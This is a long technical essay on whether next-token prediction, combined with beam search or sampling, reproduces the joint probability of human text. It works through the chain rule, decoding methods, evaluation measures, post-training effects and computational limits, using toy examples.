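# Whether next-token prediction with beam search captures the joint probability of human text, and what that implies for reasoning

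## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, at each point in a very large body of human writing. A second procedure turns the trained model's predictions into text. Beam search does this by extending several unfinished texts at once and dropping the least probable ones. Another procedure picks each token at random according to its probability. It is an open question whether prediction and search together recover the probability of whole texts as people write them, and whether reasoning loses anything if they do not.

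One side of the argument rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of any sequence into a product of next-token probabilities. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) have an imagined "optimist" conclude that for any distribution over texts, however the texts were produced, some next-token predictor matches it exactly. If people plan before they write, their planning affects the texts and therefore the probabilities.

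Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and until late 2025 Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he argues that people work out an answer in some abstract form before they put it into French or English, whereas language models "just spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture he gave at Harvard that month, he adds that small errors accumulate as a text grows. He still held this view in April 2026, when he told an audience that planning needs a world model, a system that predicts what state of the world an imagined action would lead to, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Adam Brown of Google DeepMind took the opposite view in a public debate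 that The Decoder reported, arguing that scaling up current language models can lead to ever more capable systems.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The chain rule determines which distributions a next-token predictor can express. LeCun's complaint is about the process that produces the text, and a process without planning could still, in principle, produce texts with the right frequencies. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise a problem that neither argument covers, which is that training may fail to find a perfect predictor even if one exists. Keeping these questions separate requires a few definitions.

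### Tokens and the chain rule

Tokens come from a compression scheme, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate in *Large Language Models* with the string abcababc. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the scheme replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which the scheme replaces with e to give ede. The same procedure, run on a large body of English, turns about a hundred letters and signs into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens. One special token marks the end of a text, so that texts of different lengths can all have a probability.

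The joint probability of a text is the probability of the whole sequence, P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The next-token probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability of one token given everything before it. The chain rule connects them:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The proof uses the definition of conditional probability. P(x₂ | x₁) equals P(x₁, x₂) divided by P(x₁), and each later factor is a similar ratio, so everything in the product cancels except the joint probability. This requires no assumptions about language, and Chen (2026) notes in *How Generative Models Generate* that the factorisation holds for any joint distribution. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that the left-to-right factorisation is only one of those possible.

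A toy language with two tokens, a and b, illustrates this. Every text is exactly two tokens long, so the end marker can be ignored. People write ab 44% of the time, ba 28% and bb 28%, and never write aa. The first token is therefore a with probability 0.44 and b with probability 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56. After a, the next token is always b. After b, the two tokens are equally likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.44 × 1 = 0.44 for ab and 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 for each of ba and bb, which matches the original frequencies. The 0.56 is a sum over every text that begins with b, so even the first token's probability depends on the probabilities of whole texts.

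### What training minimises

Write P for the distribution of the texts and Q for the model's. The standard training loss for one token is −log Q of the token that actually came next: near zero if the model gave it a probability near one, and large if the model thought it unlikely. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so by the chain rule the token losses add up to the loss of the text:

−log Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log Q(x₁) − log Q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

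If a model matches the toy language's probabilities exactly, its losses on the two tokens of the text ba are 0.580 and 0.693, using natural logarithms. They sum to 1.273, which is −log 0.28, where 0.28 is the joint probability of ba. Training on single tokens therefore already trains on the joint probability, and developers have not left out a separate whole-text loss.

The usual measure of how far a model is from the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over all possible texts x:

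D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm shows that it equals the model's average log loss on texts drawn from P minus the average log loss of the true probabilities on those texts. The second quantity is the entropy of P, which is 1.074 in the toy language and which training does not change. Any change to the model that lowers its average log loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

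Baptista and colleagues carry the derivation one step further. They put the chain rule for both P and Q into the logarithm, which breaks it into one term per position, and then average each term over the prefixes (the beginnings of texts) that occur in the data:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ average over true prefixes of D( P(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Suppose a model has the toy language right except that after b it assigns probability 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b. The divergence at that one spot is 0.511. The prefix b occurs in 56% of texts, so the spot contributes 0.56 × 0.511 = 0.286 to the total. Computing the divergence directly from the three whole texts also gives 0.286. Because of this weighting, a model can be badly wrong after prefixes that people seldom write, with little effect on its training loss.

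The order of P and Q matters too. The model incurs a large penalty when it gives almost no probability to a text that people do write, but only a small one when it spreads a little probability over texts that nobody writes. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) attributes models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods partly to this asymmetry.

During training, the model always predicts the next token from the true preceding text, not from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. If the training text is "ba", the model is given "b" when predicting "a", even if it gave "b" almost no chance as the first token. When the model generates text, there is no true text to supply, so it predicts each token from those it has already produced. Whether errors accumulate as a result is a separate dispute from whether the loss is the right one.

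### From probabilities to a text

Decoding is any procedure that turns next-token probabilities into a text. One natural aim is to find the mode, the single most probable complete text. Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that evaluating one next token can be quick while optimising over complete texts remains hard.

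Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the toy language it starts with b, which has probability 0.56, rather than a, which has 0.44. The next step is a tie, and either choice gives a text of probability 0.28, so greedy decoding misses ab.

Beam search hedges against such early mistakes by keeping k partial texts, where k is the beam width. It runs as follows.

1. Begin with the prompt, or with an empty text.
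2. Extend each partial text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary.
3. Score each extension by the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is the logarithm of its joint probability so far.
4. Keep the k best and discard the others for good.
5. Set aside any text that has reached the end marker, and go on extending the rest until enough texts are complete or a length limit stops the search. Return the complete text with the best score.

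With k = 1, this is greedy decoding. With k = 2, the search keeps both a and b after the first step in the toy language. The extensions are ab at 0.44, ba and bb at 0.28 each, and aa at zero, so the search returns ab, the mode. It finds the mode because a beam of two keeps every possible first token. With a real vocabulary, which is much larger than the beam, the search can drop the start of the most probable text early and never recover it.

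Each added token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, which favours short texts. Many implementations therefore divide the sum by the text's length raised to some power; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives powers between 0.6 and 1. Strictly speaking, a beam search with this correction no longer searches for the most probable text.

Ancestral sampling generates text without searching. It draws the first token at random from the model's probabilities, draws the second from the probabilities given the first, and continues until it draws the end marker. In the toy language, it draws the token a first 44% of the time, and b must follow, so it returns ab in 44% of runs and each of the other two texts in 28%. The chain rule guarantees that drawing one token at a time in this way gives exact samples from the model's joint distribution, for any model and any text length.

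Temperature changes the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 changes nothing, a T close to zero approaches greedy decoding, and a very high T makes all tokens nearly equally likely. A low temperature can make the most probable text less likely to be generated, because it sharpens each choice of token separately. In the toy language, the most probable text, ab, starts with the less probable first token. At T = 0.5, the first-token probabilities 0.44 and 0.56 become 0.38 and 0.62, so the share of ab falls from 44% to 38%.

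| Procedure | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy language itself | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% for one of the two, depending on the tie | |
| Beam search, width 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ancestral sampling | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 31% |

In this example, beam search finds the most probable text, as it is designed to do, but its output is useless as a copy of the distribution. Someone who saw only that output would conclude that every text in the language begins with a, when most begin with b. So "next-token prediction with beam search" combines a training method meant to learn the whole distribution with a decoder meant to find only its most probable text.

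Beam search goes back to Harpy, a speech recogniser that Bruce Lowerre described in a 1976 dissertation, and it later became a standard tool of machine translation. In both tasks the input largely determines the output, and a user wants the single best transcript or translation rather than a representative range of them. In open-ended writing, however, beam search tends to produce bland and repetitive text, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026. Today's chat models mostly sample, though seldom by pure ancestral sampling. They usually apply a temperature and then keep only the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 90 or 95% of the probability. This also alters the model's distribution, but far less than searching for the most probable sequence does.

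### Four distributions, and where something can go missing

*Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho, 2021) distinguishes the true distribution of texts, the sample that developers collect, the distribution that the trained model defines, and the distribution of the decoder's output. Data collection, learning and decoding are the three steps that lead from each of these to the next. Each step can lose information about the true distribution, and the distinction allows these losses to be examined separately.

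The true distribution here is the human population of texts, which Baptista and colleagues suggest thinking of as all the text currently available on Earth, online or on paper. Probability in this sense measures how typical a text is, so a common error can be more probable than a true statement that people rarely write. A model that matched the population perfectly would reproduce human mistakes as often as they occur in it.

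Developers see only a non-random part of that population. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while the median estimate for all human text on the web that Baptista and colleagues cite is 3,100 trillion. Developers also filter out duplicates and harmful material, and they change the mix of prose, code and mathematics to improve benchmark scores, which moves the sample further from what people write. Matching even a perfectly drawn sample exactly would be a mistake, because the sample gives probability zero to every text outside it, so a model with zero divergence from it could only recite its training texts. Developers hope that a model that treats similar contexts alike will match the population more closely than the sample does, but they cannot confirm this from the training loss alone.

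A model can fail to learn the right probabilities from a sample of text for two reasons. The network may be unable to represent them at any setting of its parameters, or a good setting may exist that training never reaches. The chain rule rules out neither problem. It guarantees only that generating one token at a time does not by itself prevent a model from representing any distribution. Developers also deliberately move commercial chat models away from the distribution of human text through reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers.

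The decoder can then discard some of what the model has learned, as beam search did with the texts that begin with b. This is easy to fix by sampling from the same model instead. It is harder to fix a model that has not learned the right probabilities, because no decoder can recover them from it.

It is difficult to find out where a real model loses most, because the true distribution of human text, the first of the four, is known only through samples. Kulikov and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial languages with seven tokens and texts of at most ten tokens. This gave about 12 million possible texts in all, few enough to compute every probability exactly.

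## Deciding what counts as capturing the distribution, and measuring it

Nobody can write down the true distribution of human text the way Kulikov and colleagues could for their artificial languages. A text of a thousand tokens almost never appears twice unless someone copies it, so nobody can measure its probability by counting. Its probability is the chance that some idealised process of writing would produce it, which depends on the process one has in mind.

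### What the target is

Anyone who wants to name the process has to specify the writers, the kinds of text and the period. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that a model predicted poems considerably less well than web pages or Wikipedia articles, though they could not tell whether poetry is inherently less predictable or simply fits the training data less closely. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, says that models tend to score better on texts that resemble their training data. A good score on Wikipedia therefore doesn't show that a model predicts other kinds of text equally well. Web pages now include text that language models generated, so a sample of them may not be entirely human.

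A harder problem is that what people write depends on facts, intentions and circumstances that may never appear in the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as generated by drawing a hidden context and then drawing tokens given that context. In its example, a passage begins with a visit to a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words has no access to the mention of the bar and may continue with a three-course menu. The earlier text reveals the context in this example, but it doesn't always.

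Francesco Corielli's *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* analyses cases where next-token prediction does not capture the distribution of human text, and a companion paper, *The Need for an External Observer* (2026), works through an example. Corielli distinguishes the full process, in which the next token's probability depends on both the text so far and the circumstances, from the text-only law, which averages over the circumstances that fit that text. A model trained on text alone can at best learn the text-only law, and only if the frequencies in the archive are stable. This stability is related to ergodicity, which means that a long enough record of one history shows the frequencies of the whole process. Human writing changes as history does, so its frequencies are only partly stable.

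In the toy language, people write ab 44% of the time and ba and bb 28% of the time each. These frequencies could arise because every writer picks one of the three texts at random with those probabilities, or because 44% of writers always write ab, 28% always write ba and 28% always write bb. Readers can't tell which is true from an unsigned collection with one text per writer, however large it is.

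Corielli's example has two hidden regimes. In one, the tokens 0 and 1 strictly alternate. In the other, a fair coin decides each token. Suppose the text has alternated so far, and an ideal text-only predictor therefore gives the alternating regime a probability of 0.9. It then gives the token that continues the alternation a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the coin is deciding, the correct probability is 0.5. The predictor's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, is then 0.29 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit, that of a fair coin toss. Corielli calls the difference, here 0.71 bits, the sufficiency gap. Raising the temperature does not close the gap, because it adds no information about the regime and causes errors when the alternating regime holds.

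Outside evidence can help, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output indicating that the coin is the right regime. In Corielli's model, the reliability of this evidence must exceed 0.9 to make the coin the more likely regime, because the predictor assigned the wrong regime a probability of 0.9 based on the text. At a reliability of 0.95, the probability of the alternating token falls from 0.95 to 0.66, which is still too high. The predictor must also have learned what the evidence means.

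The prediction is still correct about the joint probability of text, since the alternating token follows this prefix in 95% of the texts that begin with it, exactly as predicted. But that probability may badly mislead someone who wants to know what is going on in this particular case, which often matters more for reasoning. This shortfall comes from the evidence and would remain under any training method that used the same text.

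Models can pick up some of the traces that hidden circumstances leave in text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, next-token training recovers the probabilities of hidden concepts given the text, up to a linear transformation. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on data from several sources and found that its internal activations track how well each source fits the context. These results are compatible with Corielli's, since a model can hold the correct probabilities of the two regimes without identifying which one applies.

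### Four standards

Once the population is fixed, "capturing the joint probability" can still mean four different things:

- Scoring: given a text, the model assigns it the right probability.
- Sampling: the texts that the system generates occur as often as people write them.
- Mode-finding: the system returns the single most probable text.
- Conditioning: the model gives the right probability for any part of a text given any other part, such as a missing word given the words on both sides.

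A model with exactly the right joint distribution would meet the scoring standard, and ancestral sampling from it would meet the sampling standard. It would also define the correct mode and conditional distributions, although computing them can be infeasible. An imperfect model's performance can differ even more across the four tasks of scoring, sampling, mode-finding and conditioning.

A model that samples from the true human distribution with probability 0.01 and produces gibberish the rest of the time would still score almost perfectly on human texts. It gives every human text at least one hundredth of its true probability, so its loss on a text is at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats higher than under the true distribution (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. A program that prints a random page from a large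 library has the opposite fault, because all of its samples are human text but it gives probability zero to every page the library lacks.

Beam search on the toy language showed that a decoder can find the mode and still fail at sampling. For conditioning, suppose the second token is b and we want to infer the first. The texts ab and bb fit, with a combined probability of 0.72, and ab has probability 0.44, so the first token is a with probability 0.44 / 0.72 = 0.61. A left-to-right model determines this probability but does not output it directly. Computing it requires comparing every text that fits, and there are far too many when the gap is long and the vocabulary is realistic.

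The usual shortcut is to ask the model in a prompt. The model then predicts how the prompt continues, and its answer may differ from the conditional probability implied by its own joint distribution. *Why think step by step?* (2023) reports when such direct predictions fail in small artificial worlds of linked variables. The models matched the true conditional probabilities almost perfectly for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, but for other pairs their estimates drifted towards the marginal probability, which is how common the answer is overall. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a prompt can supply only observations, so one can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault but not on the diamond actually being there.

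### Why a small error per token does not settle the matter

Suppose a model's average loss exceeds the entropy of the text by 0.01 nats per token. This is a small figure by the usual measure, perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as it would be among 20 equally likely tokens, and an excess of 0.01 raises 20 to only 20.2. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, however, the excess adds up to 10 nats. The true distribution then gives a typical human text e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability that the model gives it. (This is an average on the logarithmic scale.)

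For example, suppose every token in a language is a fair coin toss, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.57. The model's excess loss is 0.0099 nats per token. A judge who sees one token and has to guess whether it came from the language or the model is right at most 53.5% of the time. With 1,000 tokens, the judge can count heads and be right about 99% of the time, because the language produces about 500 heads and the model about 570, each with a standard deviation of about 16.

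Statisticians express this with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure the quality of a next-token predictor over whole sequences. The distance ranges from 0 to 1. A judge who knows both distributions and considers them equally likely to be the source of a text can identify the source with probability (1 + distance) / 2. In the coin example, the distance is 0.07 for one token and about 0.97 for a thousand.

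By this measure, a model with any steady error fails once the text is long enough, but the error may be minor. The judge in the example relies only on a slight surplus of heads, and a language model that used slightly too many semicolons would be just as easy to detect. A serious fault can also add very little excess loss. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens has one step where only a single token is correct, and a model is perfect except that it gives this token a probability of 0.9. The excess is 0.105 nats for the whole proof, or about 0.0001 per token, but one generated proof in ten is wrong. Excess loss measures how far a distribution is off, but whether the difference matters for reasoning depends on where in the text it falls.

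The share of tokens that a model guesses correctly is even less informative. If the next word is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 will both guess "tea" and be right equally often, but the overconfident model has an excess loss of 1.18 nats at that point.

### Perplexity and the entropy of English

Measuring excess loss requires knowing the entropy of the text. Claude Shannon estimated it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess a text letter by letter. He counted the guesses they needed when they could see the preceding 100 letters, and put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King estimated about 1.3 bits by having people bet on the next letter, which also shows how confident they are.

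Scheibner and colleagues repeated the game with four language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They recorded the loss on each actual next token, converted it to bits per character, and averaged over 30,000 web texts. The average loss cannot fall below the entropy, so each measurement is an upper bound on the entropy. With 100 characters of context, the results lay within Shannon's bounds. The loss kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, with no sign of levelling off. The start of a long article therefore helps predict its end, and a model that captured only short-range patterns would miss part of the joint probability.

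Beyond 1,000 characters, the entropy estimates from three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. They could all be close to the true entropy, but the models are all transformers trained on similar web data and could share the same errors. Below 100 characters, the estimates differed more. Scheibner and colleagues point out that the training loss adds up over thousands of tokens, so a model can achieve a low loss while missing some short-range structure.

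These estimates are far too coarse to show that a model has the right distribution. In the coin example, an excess of 0.01 nats per token was enough to make 1,000-token texts easy to tell apart. At the 4.8 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues report for web text, that excess is only 0.003 bits per character, and Shannon's range is more than 200 times as wide. His range is also for text with only 26 letters and a space, while the models had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation. Perplexity can show that one model is closer to a given body of text than another if their tokens are comparable, but not how far the better model is from the right distribution.

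### Comparing generated text with human text

Perplexity also does not directly measure sampling, because its calculation uses no text that the model generated. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares generated text with human text directly. It distinguishes two errors. A system can generate text that people would hardly ever write, as the gibberish model above does, or be unable to generate some of the text that people write, like the library program.

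MAUVE compares several thousand human texts with several thousand generated ones. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters, 500 by default. The score is 1 if human and generated texts fall into the clusters in the same proportions, and it approaches 0 as the proportions diverge. For continuations of web text by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, greedy decoding scored 0.02 and ancestral sampling 0.88. Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, as chat models usually do, scored 0.94. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human-like the texts were.

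Cutting off improbable tokens raised GPT-2's MAUVE score from 0.88 to 0.94. If GPT-2's joint distribution had been exactly right, ancestral sampling would have reproduced the distribution of human text, and cutting off tokens could only have made the match worse. The improvement suggests that GPT-2 gives too much probability to tokens that people would not write, which the asymmetry of the training loss allows. In the same experiments, Pillutla and colleagues also built a decoder that starts with random tokens and then steers the perplexity of its text towards that of human writing. It matched the human perplexity closely but scored only 0.06 on MAUVE.

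MAUVE can also miss errors, because it compares the proportions of human and generated texts that fall in each cluster. A generated proof with one false step may well land in the same cluster as the correct proof.

Other researchers compare statistics that can be counted directly from the text. In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, Meister and Cotterell (2021) trained several kinds of model on Wikipedia, generated a million texts per setting and compared them with a million held-out human texts. The table gives their results for a transformer. Each number is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

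| Property of the text | Ancestral sampling | Nucleus sampling | Beam sampling, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Share of function words ("that", "so") | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Share of numbers and punctuation | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Beam sampling draws its extensions at random and then keeps the most probable ones, so it is milder than the beam search of the previous section. It still distorted every property in the table. The underlying model was the same, so most of that mismatch comes from decoding.

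Meister and Cotterell also found that lower perplexity does not guarantee better samples. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a perplexity of 49.3 against the transformer's 23.5, but with ancestral sampling it matched the human distributions more closely on all three properties. The transformers, however, came closest to human text in how vocabulary grows with text length. Such statistics cover only a few features of a text, so a system could match all of them and still write nonsense.

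Most datasets also contain only one human continuation of each prompt, so they can't be used to measure how much people vary. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli et al., 2023) uses data in which several people responded to the same input. The generators varied more than people did in story writing and open-ended dialogue, but less in translation and text simplification. A system can therefore be too random on one task and too uniform on another, and averaging its diversity across tasks can hide both faults.

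### Learning the same distribution in different orders

The chain rule works in any order, so models can be tested without knowing the true distribution. In the toy language, a backward model predicts the last token first and gives b a probability of 0.72. Given b, the first token is a with probability 0.61. The product is 0.44, the same probability for ab that the forward model gives. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that, in general, the perplexity of a text under a true distribution is the same for every order of its tokens. If two models learn from the same texts in different token orders and disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because they may share an error.

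Luo and colleagues found that several earlier comparisons of forward and backward models had not tested this properly. Some left out the marker that begins a text. Without it, a forward model never scores the first token and a backward model never scores the last. Even perfect models would then give different results for the text ab, because the forward calculation gives only the probability of b after a, which is 1, and the backward calculation gives only the 0.61.

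They then trained 27 GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, one for each combination of three sizes, three token orders and three random starting points. The orders were forward, backward and a fixed shuffle of the positions. On 9,413 held-out texts, the perplexities of the forward and backward models had a correlation above 0.99, but the forward models consistently did a little better. This gap was wider for the largest models (0.67 standard deviations) than for the smallest (0.19). The models trained on shuffled text did much worse, by more than two standard deviations at every size.

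All three orders describe the same joint distribution, so the differences come from what the networks learn easily. Luo and colleagues attribute them to attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, which favours the nearest and most distant ones. The small gap between forward and backward models had no detectable effect on performance in a test of identifying which of two abstracts reports the real result of a neuroscience experiment.

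*CONTESTS* (2024) compares a single model's estimates of the probability of the same short span when the estimation order changes. Of 18 models, 16 were significantly inconsistent on news text and all 18 on Wikipedia text. A left-to-right model defines only one joint probability when it reads a text from left to right, so the conflict appears when the probability is estimated in another order. This is a failure of conditioning, and a model that has it can still score text well.

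Some tests check logic instead of order. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as likely to be true. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often violate such rules, especially for negation and for objects that cannot be in two places at once, and that larger models are not always more consistent. These results bear on whether a model's probabilities can be read as beliefs. They are weak evidence about the joint probability of text, because the frequencies of sentences in human writing don't follow these rules either. People may write "Rex is a dachshund" far more often than "Rex is a mammal", even though the first implies the second, and a model that matched human text perfectly would then give the first sentence a higher probability.

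The best-known failure across directions is the reversal curse, described in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023). After further training on invented facts of the form "A is B", models could complete the sentence from A but not from B. GPT-4 correctly named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models can usually reverse a sentence that is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling what they learned in training.

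Whether this proves that next-token training misses the joint distribution depends on which of two questions the model is answering. The first is which name fills the gap in "___ is B". The joint distribution of the training texts determines the answer, A, so a model that fails to give it has failed at conditioning. The second is how a new text that begins "B is" will continue. If the training texts contain no such sentence, their joint distribution doesn't determine the answer, and a model could fit them perfectly and still get it wrong. People would generalise from one sentence to the other because they know that both describe the same fact.

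*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni et al., 2024) attributes the problem to training in a single order. In its experiments, models trained to predict tokens from many different subsets of the other tokens recalled facts in both directions much more reliably. The choice of order therefore affects what a model can retrieve, even though every order can express the same distribution.

### What post-training does to the match

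Most of these measurements concern base models, which have had no reinforcement learning. When developers add it to make a chat model, they usually include a penalty for moving away from the base model. If Q(x) is the base model's probability for a text, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible result under this objective is

new probability of x ∝ Q(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

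Suppose a base model matches the toy language exactly, the reward is 1 for ab and 0 for the other texts, and β is 1. The share of ab rises from 44% to 68%, and ba and bb fall from 28% to 16% each. The divergence from the human distribution rises from zero to 0.12 nats. Any reward that differs between texts moves a perfect base model away from the human distribution. With an imperfect base model, the reward can improve or worsen its samples. Rewards that penalise gibberish would greatly improve the samples of the gibberish model, even if they also made some human texts rarer than they should be.

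In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after. Scheibner and colleagues may have observed a similar effect. If a model's probabilities are right, the loss expected from its own predictions equals its actual loss. At long contexts, the two figures agreed closely for three of their four models. The fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, was systematically overconfident, although it predicted the text about as well as the others. Qwen3 had gone through post-training, which is a plausible cause, but one model is not enough to establish it.

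*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) compared the output of language models with a large collection of American English and found that the models' output had lower entropy per word than both human speech and writing. Rewards that concentrate probability on favoured answers would lower entropy, but so would sampling at a low temperature or from a truncated set of tokens. The comparison does not separate these causes.

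## Whether a product of next-token probabilities can represent the joint distribution

The chain rule gives every distribution over finite texts an exact next-token form. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, prove this by building the predictor. Their construction uses the prefix probability π(x), which is the total probability of all texts that begin with x. After the prefix x, the predictor gives the next token y and the end marker these probabilities:

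Q(y | x) = π(xy) / π(x)

Q(end | x) = P(x) / π(x)

Multiplying the factors for a complete text x cancels the intermediate prefix probabilities, as in the chain rule. This leaves P(x) divided by the prefix probability of the empty text, which is 1 because every text begins with the empty text.

Suppose we change the toy language so that people write ab 44% of the time, ba 28% and the single token b 28%. The prefix b has probability 0.56. After b, the predictor gives the end marker probability 0.28 / 0.56 = 0.5 and a probability 0.5. The text b then has probability 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28, which matches how often people write it.

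For a prefix that nobody ever writes, both formulas divide zero by zero, so any next-token probabilities will do.

The theorem puts no limit on the predictor's size or computation. The predictor is in effect an infinite table, and filling in one row requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. An actual model is a finite network that does a limited amount of computation for each token.

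### Predictors that never finish a text

The converse of the theorem is false, because some sets of next-token probabilities do not correspond to any distribution over finite texts. Here is one with two rules:

- The first token is a or b, with probability 1/2 each.
- After a, the next token is always a. After b, it is another b or the end marker, with probability 1/2 each.

The next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, but the only finite texts are b, bb, bbb and so on, whose probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2. The other half of the probability goes to an endless string of a's.

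Probability can leak even if the predictor can stop at any point. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network whose probability of stopping after t tokens is 1/(eᵗ + 1). This falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.12 and so on, so quickly that the network has only a 70% chance of ever stopping. If the probabilities fall more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the text is still going after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero.

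Researchers call a predictor tight if the text it generates ends with probability 1. A predictor is tight if and only if some eₜ equals 1 or the sum e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … is infinite, where eₜ is the probability that the text stops at step t, given that it has not stopped earlier.

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its internal activations stay within fixed bounds however long the text grows, so the probability of the end marker never falls below some positive constant, and the sum of these probabilities over an endless text is infinite. Leakage therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from representing human text. The constant could be one in a billion, though, so we can infer little from the result about when a text will end. The result also applies only to sampling from the unaltered model, because a decoder that cuts off improbable tokens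 can remove the end marker at every step and run forever.

### Next tokens that are hard to compute

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, construct a set of texts that are easy to score as wholes but hard to predict token by token. Each text is a logical formula followed by an assignment of true and false values that satisfies it. One such formula is

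(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

and 1101 is a suitable assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Checking a text only requires substituting the values. A valid text of length n gets a score of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, an invalid one gets zero, and a text's probability is its score divided by the sum of all scores. All the satisfying assignments of a formula have the same length, so they are equally probable.

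A next-token predictor that has just read the formula must give the probability that A₁ is true. In the example, 11 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula, and A₁ is true in eight of those 11, so the probability is 8/11, or about 0.73. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and nobody knows a method that avoids an exponential search in every case.

Even finding out whether the probability is above zero can be this hard. If we add a new variable N in front of any formula and write "not N, or the original formula", the new formula always has a solution, because N can be false. But N can be true only if the original formula has a solution. A predictor that gave the right probability for N would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solutions to such problems are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, not always quick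 to find.

The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, as most complexity theorists believe. This means that no family of programs whose size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the input can solve every satisfiability problem, even with precomputed data. The precomputed data correspond to a model's parameters, which may come from any amount of training, so more data or longer training cannot remove the limit. Lin and colleagues also show that approximating the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor is hard, even when the correct probabilities are above zero and the predictor may use randomness.

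This result concerns the worst case as texts grow longer. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough model exists, though its size may have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length. Lin and colleagues do not know whether most sets of texts that are easy to check have the same problem. A model that fails only on rare, difficult formulas can still have a small divergence from the true distribution.

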